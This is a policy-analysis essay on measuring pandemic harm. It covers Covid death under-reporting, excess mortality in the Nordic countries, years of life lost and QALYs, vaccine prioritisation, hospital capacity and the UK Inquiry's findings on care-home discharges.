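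One study measured under-reporting as excess deaths minus reported Covid deaths, both as a percentage of average annual deaths in the previous three years. Under-reporting was 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points lower in countries with an election ahead. The effect appeared only in the more democratic countries, and upcoming parliamentary elections made no difference. The study's proposed explanation is that voters punish dishonesty. In Gallup polling from 2020, people in democracies trusted their government less where under-reporting was greater.

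Both results could be right, because an election gives a government a motive to understate deaths but also a reason not to if voters can find out and respond. The samples also differ, since Kpeli and colleagues left out closed autocracies and every country that voted in 2020, while Karlinsky and Shayo covered a wider group of countries for two years. But the Freiburg result rests on only 24 countries with elections ahead, and the estimate of how the effect changes with the level of democracy is imprecise. Both studies provide stronger evidence that independent institutions improve reporting than that elections do.

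Local officials can have reasons to understate deaths, as officials in China did with infections. *Encouraged to cheat* links under-reporting in Russia's regions in early 2020 to federal incentives and regional leaders' career concerns. In India in 2021, journalists and medical experts described supervisors telling crematorium workers not to list Covid-19 as the cause of death, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How much are countries underreporting COVID-19 cases and deaths*.

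Under-reporting may also cause deaths. Neumayer and Plümper argue that a falsely low toll makes the virus seem less dangerous, so people take fewer precautions and governments have less reason to impose restrictions. Consistent with this, research on Russian regions published by the Cato Institute found lower compliance with restrictions where under-reporting was greater, though other differences between the regions could explain part of that pattern.

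New York State misled people about where nursing-home residents had died, without changing its overall death toll. Its health department counted residents as nursing-home deaths only if they died in the home, and as hospital deaths if they died after going to hospital. The distinction mattered because critics were attacking Governor Andrew Cuomo for a March 2020 order that nursing homes accept patients recovering from Covid-19.

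In January 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that the health department might have undercounted nursing-home deaths by as much as 50%. Within hours the department released figures that raised the number from fewer than 9,000 to more than 12,700. One of Cuomo's aides later told legislators that the administration had held back data because it feared how the federal Justice Department would use them. The state's definition was defensible, but withholding the other figure made its nursing-home policy look better than it was.

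### Sweden and its neighbours

Even accurate and complete death records can support opposite conclusions, depending on which years are counted. In spring 2020 Sweden relied mostly on voluntary distancing, while Denmark, Finland and Norway imposed much more extensive closures. All four countries have excellent death registers. *The aftermath of COVID-19* compares their excess mortality against a 2015 to 2019 baseline. Sweden had by far the highest of the four in 2020. In both 2021 and 2022 it had the lowest, and Finland had the highest. Over all three years, Sweden, Denmark and Norway had similar levels, while Finland's was twice as high.

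Sweden, however, still had the most confirmed Covid deaths per head of the four at the end of 2022. The two measures often rank countries differently. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022) ranked countries by both in *Gaps Between Official and Excess Covid-19 Mortality Measures* and found that about three-fifths were in a different quartile on one measure than on the other.

The baseline probably accounts for some of Finland's poor result, because its elderly population was growing quickly and deaths would have risen anyway. Sweden's low figures for 2021 and 2022 may partly reflect the deaths of very frail people in 2020 who would otherwise have died in those years. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) covers the same three years. *Cause-specific excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden*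 (Nilsson, Emilsson and colleagues, 2024) divides the excess by cause of death, which can help to show how much of the later excess was due to Covid-19.

The right window depends on the question. The 2020 figures are more relevant to whether Sweden should have imposed stricter measures that spring, because the four countries' policies differed most then and there was no vaccine. Those figures count heavily against Sweden's choice. A three-year window is fairer to the strategy as a whole, because it also counts deaths that a lockdown would only have postponed by a year. But vaccination, new variants and the return of influenza also affect the three-year total, so it is weaker evidence about the decisions of March 2020.

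### When a death count can serve as a target

A death count can be a good target in a country that registers nearly all deaths promptly, if the ministers judged by the count do not control it. Karlinsky and Shayo found that weak capacity explained only a minor part of the misreporting, so better record-keeping is not enough. The statistical office also needs to be able to publish total deaths without a minister's permission.

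Excess deaths are the better basis for judging a policy. A health ministry cannot reduce them by narrowing its definition of a Covid death, and they include people who die because restrictions delay their treatment. The government should publish its baseline method and time window before it knows the results, so that it cannot choose the ones that make it look best. It should also avoid targets more precise than the baseline allows. In the invented country, the choice of baseline changed the result by 3,000 deaths, which is enough to decide whether the strict policy meets a target of 6,000 excess deaths but not whether it meets a target of 30,000.

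Confirmed deaths are more useful than excess deaths from week to week, because they are available sooner. Their trend can be right even when their level is wrong. If a country misses half its Covid deaths every week, its count will still double when deaths double. The trend becomes unreliable when testing or the definition of a Covid death changes, so officials should continue the old series alongside the new one for a while.

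Neither confirmed deaths nor excess deaths are a good trigger for restrictions, because people die weeks after they catch the virus. When infections grow as fast as they did in March 2020, a government that waits for deaths to rise will act far too late. Both counts also weight every death equally, however long the person could otherwise have expected to live.

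## Lives or years of life

Years of life lost (YLL) gives more weight to the deaths of people who had longer left to live:

YLL = Σ d(a) × e(a),

where d(a) is the number of people who die at age a and e(a) is the average number of years that people of that age have left. Analysts usually take e(a) from a life table, which lists remaining life expectancy at each age.

Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first would save ten people aged 85 who each have 5 years left, and the second would save three people aged 45 who each have 36 years left. The first saves 3.3 times as many lives, but the second saves more years of life, 108 against 50, because each 45-year-old has 7.2 times as many years left as each 85-year-old.

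A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also takes account of health. Each year a person lives gets a weight q between 0 (dead) and 1 (full health), and the total is

QALYs = Σ q(t), summed over the years t that the person lives.

Researchers get these weights from surveys, as Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*. They may ask people to rate a state of health on a scale, or ask how many years of life they would give up to be well or what risk of death they would accept for a cure. A British analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of a whole-area testing pilot of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, took 9.97 years as the average loss of life per Covid death and multiplied it by 0.726, the average weight for people aged 75 and over, to get 7.24 QALYs. Discounting future years by 1.5% a year reduced the figure to 6.78.

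QALYs also include harm to people who survive. The same analysis assumed that 10% of cases lead to lasting symptoms, with a loss of 0.15 QALYs each, or 0.015 per case. If 0.9% of infections are fatal, as Ferguson and colleagues assumed in March 2020, deaths account for a loss of about 0.065 QALYs per infection, and lasting symptoms make up nearly a fifth of the total loss. If vaccines cut the fatality rate to 0.1%, lasting symptoms cause twice as much loss as deaths. The 0.15 figure is a rough guess based on fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, but a death count becomes a worse proxy for lost health as a disease becomes less deadly.

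### Were the victims about to die anyway?

In *COVID-19*, Hanlon, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) tested the claim, made by some commentators early in the pandemic, that most victims were so old and ill that they would soon have died of something else. They applied a standard life table to the ages of 6,801 people who died in Italy, which gave an average loss of 14 years for men and 12 for women. They then adjusted for 11 long-term illnesses by estimating how common these were among the dead and, from Welsh health records, how long people with them live. This reduced the losses to 11.6 and 9.4 years. Among victims over 80, those with none of the illnesses lost more than ten years on average and those with six or more lost less than three.

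Hungary published the illnesses of every person who died of Covid-19, so Ferenci (2021), in *Different approaches to quantify years of life lost from COVID-19*, could make the same adjustment for each person. This lowered the estimated average loss among victims over 50 from 10.5 years to 9.2. Both adjusted estimates are probably still too high, because they account for whether someone had heart failure, for example, but not how severe it was.

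*Life lost due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hughes, Barnard and colleagues, 2026) used much better data, from the health records of 62 million people in England, which also showed who lived in a care home or received palliative care. The study simulated survival with and without the infection for the 1.3 million people aged 65 and over who tested positive. The median difference was 4.8 years for women and 4.4 for men, and ranged from 14.4 years for women in their late sixties to 1.2 for men over 90. The study estimated that 23.5% of the people over 65 who died with Covid-19 would have died within a year anyway, and that 28% would have lived at least five more years.

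These medians understate the total loss, which depends on the mean, because some victims lost decades. But the researchers also applied results for everyone who tested positive to the people who died, who were probably frailer, and this would overstate the loss. Five to ten years lost per death seems reasonable.

The example of the invented country uses ten years of life lost per death. Halving that figure would not change how the three policies rank on years lost, but the strict policy would save fewer years of life for the poverty it adds. Moving from moderate to strict restrictions adds 400,000 poverty-years, which is about three for each year of life saved if a death means ten years lost, and six if it means five.

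Rubo and Czuppon (2022) argue in *Years of life lost estimates cannot always be taken at face value* that the average death from any cause "loses" nine or ten years, because life tables give everyone some remaining life expectancy, even at 110. A scientist who studied the deaths of people who regularly ate jackfruit would find about ten years lost per death, even if the fruit were harmless, and might conclude that it shortens lives. In Hungary, Ferenci estimated the average loss for all deaths before the pandemic at 11.1 years, slightly more than for a Covid death.

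Rubo and Czuppon use a second example to show why it would be wrong to conclude that Covid deaths caused no loss. If a serial killer murdered only old people, subtracting the average loss would give a negative total, as if the murders had prolonged life. The jackfruit problem is about whether the supposed cause killed anyone. Excess deaths largely settle that question for Covid-19, because something harmless, like the fruit, would not have raised total deaths.

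If many of the pandemic's victims were already close to death, deaths should have fallen below normal afterwards, a pattern called mortality displacement. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), at the University of Hong Kong, looked for it in 34 countries in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*. They projected each country's 2015 to 2019 trend forward, added up the excess deaths for 2020 to 2022 and compared the total with any shortfall in 2023 and 2024. Poland had 520 excess deaths per 100,000 people and then a shortfall of 110, so displacement was 21%. It was also 21% in Latvia and 10% in Greece. The other 31 countries had no statistically significant displacement. Among people aged 85 and over, displacement was significant in 10 of the 13 countries where the researchers could calculate it.

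Chen and colleagues call it a "myth" that the older people who died were already near death, but their method cannot fully support that conclusion. If someone who would have died in late 2021 died in April 2020 instead, the resulting drop in deaths falls within the pandemic years and never appears as a later shortfall. Continuing excess deaths can also hide a shortfall, and most of the European countries still had more deaths than expected in 2024.

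The English records give stronger evidence that most victims were not close to death, but they also show that many deaths were brought forward by only a short time. Hughes and colleagues recalculated England's excess deaths after removing people who had already died of Covid-19 from the number expected to die later. This raised the total for people over 65 up to the end of 2022 from about 115,000 to 174,000. The lower figure misses many people who lost only months of life, as does the three-year comparison between Sweden and its neighbours.

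### Who should get the vaccine first

In early 2021 countries had too few vaccine doses and had to decide who would get them first. In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) simulated giving priority to people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults or people over 60, or offering doses to everyone at once. In the main simulations the vaccine was 90% effective and 0.2% of the population received it each day. The R0 values used in the simulations allow for restrictions already in force.

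| Quantity to minimise | Best group to start with, R0 of 1.2 or less | Best group to start with, R0 of 1.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | Ages 20 to 49 | Ages 20 to 49 |
| Deaths | Ages 20 to 49 | Over 60 |
| Years of life lost | Ages 20 to 49 | Over 60 |

Younger adults have more contacts, so vaccinating them does more to slow the virus. If it is spreading slowly, this protects older people indirectly. If it is spreading quickly, vaccination at that pace cannot contain it, and doses do more good when they go directly to the people most likely to die. Starting with the over-60s minimised deaths at an R0 of 1.5 even when the researchers assumed vaccine effectiveness fell to 50% by age 80. At an R0 of 1.15, the best choice depended on the country and the speed of vaccination, but the differences were often small.

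Who should be vaccinated first therefore depended on whether the goal was to minimise infections or deaths, but mostly not on whether it was to save lives or years of life. In *Vaccinating the Oldest Against Covid-19*, Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter (2021) found that vaccinating the oldest first saved both the most lives and the most years of life in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Researchers had expected that vaccinating people of an intermediate age would save the most years of life per dose.

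A vaccine dose saves lives in proportion to the Covid death rate at the recipient's age, and years of life in proportion to that rate multiplied by remaining life expectancy. The years saved per dose therefore rise with age as long as the death rate grows faster, in percentage terms, than remaining life expectancy shrinks. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the death rate rose by about 11% per year of age, which multiplies it by about 65 over 40 years. In the example of the two programmes, a 45-year-old had 7.2 times as many years left as an 85-year-old. A dose would therefore save about 65 times as many lives at 85 as at 45, and about nine times as many years.

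Remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year with each year of age, because a person who reaches an older age has survived risks that killed others. At age a, it falls at a proportional rate of 1/e(a) − μ(a) per year, where e(a) is remaining life expectancy and μ(a) is the death rate from all causes. For an 80-year-old with nine years left and a 5.5% annual risk of death, that is about 5.6% a year, half the rate at which the Covid risk rises with age.

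Saving the most lives and saving the most years of life lead to different vaccination priorities where Covid risk rises less steeply with age. *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä, 2021) found that in 12 of 40 countries, a rule based on years would not put the oldest first. In Peru, the years saved per dose peaked at age 70. *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* found that three quarters of the years lost by early January 2021 came from deaths before 75, a larger share than the image of Covid as a disease of the very old suggests.

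Totals can also mislead when age groups differ in size. *Risk factor targeting for vaccine prioritization during the COVID-19 pandemic* simulated vaccinating one age group at a time and measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), the sum of years lost to early death and years lived in poor health, with the latter weighted by severity. The last two columns below show its totals divided by the number of people vaccinated.

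| Age group | People vaccinated | Deaths averted | DALYs averted | Deaths averted per 100,000 vaccinated | DALYs averted per 100,000 vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 1.3 million | 3,100 | 20,000 | 240 | 1,550 |
| 70–79 | 2.2 million | 2,100 | 29,000 | 95 | 1,320 |
| 60–69 | 3.7 million | 1,900 | 39,000 | 52 | 1,060 |
| 50–59 | 4.6 million | 1,100 | 32,000 | 24 | 690 |

Vaccinating people in their sixties averts the most DALYs in total, but only because there are so many of them. When doses are scarce, the benefit per dose is what matters, and it is highest for the over-80s in both deaths and DALYs averted.

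Dushoff, Colijn and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission dynamics are crucial to COVID-19 vaccination policy*, objected that Goldstein and colleagues had measured only the benefit of protecting a person directly from death. A vaccinated frontline worker may also avoid infecting several older people. The objection is right in principle, and the simulations by Bubar and colleagues suggest that it matters most when transmission is already low.

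In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a simulation of ventilator shortages, allocating ventilators by age also saved both the most lives and the most years of life, but priority went to younger patients. Ventilators do the most good for patients who are likely to survive with one, whereas vaccines most benefit people at high risk of dying without them.

### Is it fair to count years?

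The simplest argument for counting years is that people care about them in their own lives. *Queue questions*, a paper on the ethics of vaccine priority, points out that nobody is indifferent between a treatment that adds a few days and one that adds many years. Members of the British public who were given a series of dilemmas about intensive care overwhelmingly chose to treat patients with longer life expectancy.

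In *Utilitarianism and the Pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) argue that counting years is not ageist, because a year has the same value whoever lives it. Counting years would favour an older patient over a younger one who had less time left to live.

The fair-innings argument is based on equality: everyone should have a chance at a normal lifespan, so a person who dies at 45 has suffered an unfairness that a person who dies at 85 has not. This can conflict with maximising the years of life saved, because vaccinating the oldest first may save the most years but gives them to people who have already had long lives. Someone who cares only about fair innings might still vaccinate 45-year-olds first. With a ninefold difference in years saved per dose, that would sacrifice a great many years of life for equality.

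Opponents of weighting by years reply that an 85-year-old's remaining life is all that person has, just as a 45-year-old's is. Taken literally, this implies that extending a life by a day matters as much as extending it by 40 years, which few people accept. A better objection is that governments should not rank citizens by age, because this encourages contempt for old people and invites abuse. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a rule against discrimination could have better consequences overall, even if it sometimes leads to a worse decision. Defenders of age weighting argue that everyone is young once and so benefits from the rule. This argument is weak in a rare emergency, since people who were 85 in 2020 had probably never received a comparable benefit.

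The disability objection applies specifically to QALYs. Suppose two people would each live ten more years if saved, one in full health and one with a disability given a weight of 0.6 in surveys. Saving the first counts as 10 QALYs and the second as only 6, although both may want to live just as much. The weights are also questionable because healthy people are poor at predicting what life with an illness is like, as Adler and colleagues note. They would keep QALYs but give extra value to gains for people who are worse off.

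Another answer is to count every added year of life as one, whatever the person's health, and to use quality weights only for illness that a policy causes or prevents. This removes the penalty for being disabled, but it values a year of permanent unconsciousness as highly as a year of good health. That drawback seems acceptable for policies that affect whole populations.

Even unweighted years can disadvantage disabled and poor people, because many of them have shorter life expectancies. Hanlon and Hughes's adjustments for illness give a more accurate estimate of the years of life lost in the pandemic, but a government that used them to set priorities would give less weight to saving people who were already ill. One standard life table for everybody is fairer for setting priorities, even though it overstates the years some people would gain.

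### Healthy life lost from all causes

Health agencies have long used QALYs and DALYs to choose which treatments and programmes to fund, particularly in poorer countries. The usual aim is to minimise healthy life lost from all causes, so a Covid death has no special status. If a person who dies of Covid loses five to ten years of life, preventing the death of a child with 70 years left counts for as much as preventing 7 to 14 Covid deaths. A lockdown that interrupts childhood vaccination could therefore do more harm than its effect on the number of deaths suggests.

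In the invented country, the strict policy saves 250,000 more years of life than the light one, or about nine days per inhabitant. By this reasoning, it would be the worse policy for health if it led to the loss of more than nine days of healthy life per inhabitant in other ways, such as through missed cancer screening. Losses in real countries can also look small when averaged over the population. Rousson and Locatelli (2022), in *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality*, calculated that men in Spain lost an average of 5.0 days of life each to the pandemic in 2020. That loss occurred with restrictions in place, so it is not an estimate of what restrictions saved.

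The all-causes approach is useful because it counts deaths that happen later and are hard to trace to a policy. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that governments may have neglected such deaths because people care more about identifiable victims and about deaths happening now.

The approach also has the weakness of treating many small losses as equal to a few large ones. Ten million people losing nine days each lose about as much life in total as 25,000 people losing ten years each, but many people would consider the second much worse. But restrictions also harm some people more than others. A patient whose doctors find a cancer a year late may lose as many years as someone who dies of Covid-19.

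## Keeping hospitals within capacity

"Flattening the curve" means slowing an epidemic so that fewer people need hospital care at the same time. Spreading the same number of infections over a longer period can reduce deaths, because someone who needs a ventilator is much more likely to survive if one is free.

Kadri and colleagues studied Covid patients in 558 American hospitals between March and August 2020. The odds of dying were twice as high when a hospital was under the most extreme strain as when it was relatively quiet, and they attributed nearly a quarter of the deaths to strain. The odds were already about a tenth higher at moderate strain, so care was getting worse well before hospitals were full.

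### How much flattening can achieve

The basic epidemic model, called SIR, divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infectious (I) or recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person passes on the virus when everyone is susceptible, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious, so R0 = β/γ. Infections peak when the population reaches the immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, which is 60% for an R0 of 2.5.

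In an uncontrolled epidemic, about 23% of the population is infectious at that peak. These people go on to infect others, so the epidemic overshoots the 60% threshold. If z is the share who ever catch the virus, each person meets an average of R0 × z infectious contacts over the whole epidemic, and the chance of meeting none is e^(−R0·z). The final share therefore satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0·z),

which gives 89% for an R0 of 2.5.

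Restrictions can stop infections from overshooting the herd immunity threshold by ensuring that few people are infectious when the population reaches it. They cannot keep total infections below that threshold, 60% of the population, unless they last indefinitely. If a government lifts them when half the population is immune, R rises to 1.25 and infections increase again. If 0.5% of infections are fatal, an uncontrolled epidemic kills about 45,000 people per 10 million, while one slowed enough to stop at 60% kills 30,000.

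These figures assume no vaccine, lasting immunity and an equal chance of everyone meeting everyone else. Uneven mixing lowers the totals. In the more detailed simulation by Ferguson and colleagues, 81% of people caught the virus at an R0 of 2.4, compared with 88% in the simple model.

The figures are also based on a constant fatality rate, which leaves out the main reason for flattening the curve. In an invented example, 1% of infections require intensive care. Half of these patients die if they receive it, and nine in ten die if they don't. A population of 10 million has 800 intensive care beds and each patient needs one for ten days, so the beds can take 80 new patients a day.

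| Invented example, 10 million people | People infected | Deaths if everyone gets care | Deaths with 800 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled, over 90 days | 8.9 million | 45,000 | 77,000 |
| Slowest controlled epidemic | 6 million | 30,000 | 30,000 |

In the uncontrolled epidemic, only 7,200 of the 89,000 patients who need intensive care get it. Flattening the curve prevents 47,000 deaths, about two thirds of them by giving intensive care to patients who would otherwise not get it. But 60,000 patients still need intensive care in the controlled epidemic, and treating them all at 80 a day takes 750 days.

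If demand doubles every five days, doubling the number of beds gives the government only five more days before hospitals fill. In the controlled epidemic, doubling the beds halves the 750-day duration but leaves deaths at 30,000.

### Why capacity is a poor goal

Policies that keep hospitals within capacity can lead to very different numbers of deaths. Suppose a vaccine arrives after one year. If the invented population keeps its 800 intensive-care beds full until then, it will have 29,200 intensive-care patients and 14,600 deaths. If it fills only a tenth of the beds, it will have 1,460 deaths.

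Letting infections rise to the limit of hospital capacity allows no more social contact at first than holding them at a lower level. Holding infections steady requires an R of 1 whether there are 8,000 infections a day or 800, so at an R0 of 2.5 people must cut their contacts to 40% of normal in either case. The higher level allows more contact only as immunity builds up. After a year, 29% of people are immune and contacts can return to 56% of normal, compared with 41% at the lower level. Some people might accept 13,000 more deaths for the extra contact and many would not, but a government cannot decide by looking at hospital capacity.

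Hospital capacity works better as a constraint than as an objective, because exceeding it makes every other outcome worse. Running out of beds raises the death rate from Covid-19 and from everything else that hospitals treat. A government can therefore insist on staying within capacity before it decides how to weigh deaths against income or schooling.

### Hospital-based triggers

Ferguson and colleagues designed their intensive-care trigger to keep hospitals within capacity. The trigger controlled only general distancing and the closure of schools and universities. Throughout, people with symptoms isolated and their households stayed at home.

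The trigger has to be far below capacity because infections take two to three weeks to lead to hospital admissions. If demand doubles every five days, it grows eightfold in 15 days and sixteenfold in 20, so most of the rise in hospital patients comes after the government has acted. This is why starting at 400 cases a week led to a peak of 4,900 occupied beds. Adler and colleagues later compared strict and lax triggers by their effect on overall wellbeing, which bed counts don't measure.

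California chose a trigger much closer to the limit. In December 2020 it ordered people to stay at home in any region where fewer than 15% of intensive-care beds were available. Southern California fell below 15% within days, and less than two weeks later its official availability figure was zero. That figure was adjusted downward when Covid patients took up an unusually large share of beds, so it did not mean that every bed was full. Several counties around San Francisco took the sounder approach of imposing the order before they reached the threshold.

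Germany first based its restrictions on infection counts. In April 2021 a federal law imposed restrictions on districts with more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people a week. Vaccination then made infections much less likely to lead to hospital admission, so the same number of cases put less pressure on beds. In September 2021 Germany made hospital admissions the main indicator, and that November federal and state leaders agreed on thresholds of three, six and nine weekly admissions per 100,000 people. Above three, for example, only people who had been vaccinated or had recovered could enter many leisure venues. Admissions were more relevant than case counts but slower to reflect new infections, and late reports from hospitals made the latest figures too low.

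The United States made a similar change in February 2022. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had based its indoor mask recommendations mainly on infections, but it began combining new cases with Covid admissions and the share of staffed beds occupied by Covid patients. In counties with few cases, it advised masks once weekly admissions reached 20 per 100,000 people or Covid patients filled 15% of beds. In counties with many cases, the thresholds were 10 admissions or 10% of beds.

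When a virus is very common, admissions can also be a weak guide to how many people it is making seriously ill. In January 2022 New York State reported that about four in ten of its hospital patients with Covid-19 had been admitted for another reason. These patients still burdened hospitals because they needed isolation.

### Was the NHS overwhelmed?

Britain had little spare hospital capacity when the pandemic began. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, it had about 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people in 2019, while Germany had nearly eight. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on healthcare, published on 19 March 2026, found that the National Health Service (NHS) also entered the pandemic with high bed occupancy and many staff vacancies. The Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) summarises Hallett's conclusion that the health systems came close to collapse.

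Boris Johnson and Matt Hancock insisted that the NHS was never overwhelmed, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 3 report*, a summary by barristers representing bereaved families. Hallett explained that politicians took "overwhelmed" to mean total collapse, the Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* reports. She thought there was "clearly overwhelm" because patients could not always get into hospital or intensive care.

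The Inquiry treated this as a question of semantics, but the definition matters if capacity is a constraint, because hospitals can nominally add beds by giving each patient less care. In the statement accompanying the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, Hallett says that intensive-care nurses normally looked after one patient each, but from the end of March 2020 could be responsible for up to four. Some English hospitals nearly ran out of oxygen and diverted patients elsewhere. British hospitals stayed within capacity by the ministers' definition, but exceeded it if capacity means being able to give intensive care to the usual standard to everyone who would normally receive it.

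The second definition is closer to what the public needs, and the American evidence on strain also suggests that more patients die long before a hospital starts turning people away. A government could make this definition measurable by setting limits on patients per nurse, ambulance waits and occupied beds.

### The patients who stayed away

Hospitals also made room by treating fewer people for other conditions. The NHS in England suspended non-urgent operations in spring 2020, and millions of people across the United Kingdom had operations cancelled. Some people waiting for a hip replacement deteriorated until surgery was no longer possible. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland paused cancer screening, and Hallett concluded that the lack of bowel cancer screening led to late diagnoses and ultimately to deaths.

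Other patients stayed away from hospital. NHS England recorded about 917,000 visits to accident and emergency departments in April 2020, 57% fewer than in April 2019. Some of this fall was harmless, since people who stay at home have fewer road accidents and catch fewer infections. The fall in heart-attack patients is more worrying. Mafham and colleagues found that English hospital admissions for acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and closely related emergencies) fell from about 3,000 a week in 2019 to about 1,800 by the end of March 2020, and were still 16% below normal in late May.

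The Inquiry found that "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" may have contributed to this decline by inadvertently giving the impression that healthcare was closed. The slogan is unlikely to be the main cause, because Mafham and colleagues found that admissions had begun falling in mid-February, more than a month before the government adopted it. Doctors in Austria and northern Italy, where the slogan wasn't used, also reported falls of between a quarter and two fifths that spring. Fear of catching the virus in hospital could explain the decline in all three places. The slogan may still have made things worse by presenting hospital visits as a burden on others.

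It is hard to estimate how many people died as a result. Newswav's headline, *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*, makes a stronger claim than the Inquiry's summary, which gives no number. Researchers examining death certificates in England and Wales found about 2,100 more deaths than expected from acute heart and circulatory conditions between March and June 2020. Deaths from these causes rose sharply at home but barely changed in hospital, which suggests that many people sought help too late or not at all. However, about one in twenty of the certificates also mentioned Covid-19, and others may have involved undetected infections.

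The delayed care shows up more slowly in waiting lists. England's list for planned treatment was about 4.5 million before the pandemic. It fell below 4 million in May 2020 because few people were seeing a doctor who could refer them, so a minister judged by the list's length would have seemed to be doing well. The Newswav article reports that the list reached a record 7.77 million treatments in September 2023, for 6.5 million patients, and was still 7.25 million at the end of January 2026. The pandemic did not cause all of that growth, since the list had been rising for years beforehand and strikes disrupted care in 2022 and 2023.

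### Discharging patients to care homes

On 17 March 2020 NHS leaders told English hospitals to free at least 30,000 of their roughly 100,000 general beds. They expected to free about half of these by discharging patients who were medically fit to leave. About 25,000 people went from hospitals to care homes over the following month, most without a Covid-19 test.

The Inquiry published its report on the care sector on 20 October 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, Hallett criticised how the governments sped up discharges, but not the decision to do so. Without tests, many care homes did not know whether new arrivals had the virus. Official guidance in England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not tell homes to isolate them, which she called a "significant oversight". Scotland had acted earlier. Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module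 6)* reproduces a statement in which she says the aim of protecting the NHS sometimes came at the expense of people who used and provided care.

The High Court had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. According to Fox's *Matt Hancock defends Covid care home plan as 'the least-worst decision'*, the judges accepted the need to discharge patients but found it irrational not to advise that new arrivals without symptoms stay apart from other care home residents for 14 days.

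The health authorities' defence is that nobody yet knew how much people without symptoms spread the virus. In its closing statement to the Inquiry, the UK Health Security Agency (2025) argued that scientists should not adopt every new hypothesis at once, and that the uncertainty lasted until autumn 2020. It also quoted Chris Whitty's warning that treating everybody as equally infectious would have seriously harmed society. This is a good argument about the whole population, but a much weaker one about patients leaving hospitals where the virus was spreading, who were about to live among some of the people most likely to die from it. The government's advisers had already recorded on 4 February that they could not rule out transmission without symptoms. However, many care homes lacked the space or staff to isolate these patients.

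### How many infections did discharge cause?

More than 43,000 people died with Covid-19 in British care homes between March 2020 and July 2022. That total includes all such deaths, whatever the source of infection. EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Isolation Gap in Care Home Transfers* (2026) notes that the Inquiry did not estimate how many infections resulted from the missing isolation advice.

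The largest English study suggests that infections caught in hospital started only a small share of care-home outbreaks. Flannagan, Chudasama and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution of nosocomial seeding to long-term care facility COVID-19 outbreaks*, linked 149,129 cases among care-home residents to hospital records from March 2020 to June 2021. They found 431 outbreaks, 2.7% of the total, in which the first known case had probably caught the virus in hospital. These outbreaks accounted for 1,335 deaths, 3.6% of the deaths among residents with the virus.

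The method depends on testing, and tests were scarcest when hospitals were discharging patients most quickly. A resident who brought the virus from hospital in late March and was never tested would not be recorded as the first case. Even if the study detected only a quarter of the outbreaks that discharges started, the true share would be about 11%. But this is an average over 16 months, and the share may have been much higher in the first few weeks.

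*Risk factors for outbreaks of COVID‐19 in care homes following hospital discharge* (Emmerson, Adamson and colleagues, 2021), one of two Welsh studies of that early period, followed 1,068 homes between February and June 2020. Of these, 544 received patients from hospital and 330 had an outbreak. The study compared the rate of first outbreaks 7 to 21 days after a discharge with the rate at other times. After adjusting for the size and type of home, the rate was 15% higher following a discharge, with an uncertainty interval from 11% lower to 47% higher, which is consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

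Adjusting for size matters because large homes take in more discharged patients but also have more staff who can bring the virus in, so discharges can be wrongly blamed for outbreaks. *Intensity of COVID-19 in care homes following hospital discharge* also found no significant association in 923 homes after adjusting for size. In its model of how outbreaks develop, however, discharges significantly raised the number of later cases. Discharge may therefore have made some outbreaks worse even if it rarely started them.

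In *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot*, the economist David Paton (2026) concludes that the evidence blaming hospital discharges for care-home deaths is "thin", and thinks that quality of care and staffing explain more of the differences between homes. The studies support him on the pandemic as a whole, but the evidence for March and April 2020 is too weak to rule out a larger role for discharges. Even a small percentage of care-home deaths represents many people.

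### Would collapse have been worse?

Hancock told the Inquiry that discharging patients was the least bad option, and that nobody had shown him an alternative that would have saved more lives. In a March 2020 email, Jenny Harries, then deputy chief medical officer, described a "bleak picture" of what would follow if hospitals overflowed, according to BreakingNews.ie's *People with Covid discharged to care homes over fears for NHS*.

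The shortage of beds justified emptying wards. English hospitals usually had more than 90% of their general beds full, leaving fewer than 10,000 free, but on 12 April 2020 they were treating about 19,000 Covid patients. Without discharges and cancelled operations, thousands of people who needed oxygen would have had no bed. Many more people would probably have died than the 1,335 who died in the outbreaks that Flannagan and colleagues traced to hospitals.

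The NHS freed more beds than it needed. The Health Service Journal reported that about four in ten general beds were empty in mid-April. Forecasts on 17 March were too uncertain for officials to have known this, but they could have slowed discharges as the beds emptied. England later set up separate homes for discharged patients who had tested positive. These homes took time to organise, so the strongest criticism is that nobody had planned them before the pandemic.

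The blog post *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026) treats the episode as an example of Goodhart's law: hospital capacity became the target, and meeting it harmed care-home residents. This is partly right. Free beds did save lives, so the target still served the goal, but officials could see the number of free beds every day and had no prompt count of care-home deaths until mid-April. A policy that moves patients out of hospital needs data on what happens to them next, starting from the day it begins.

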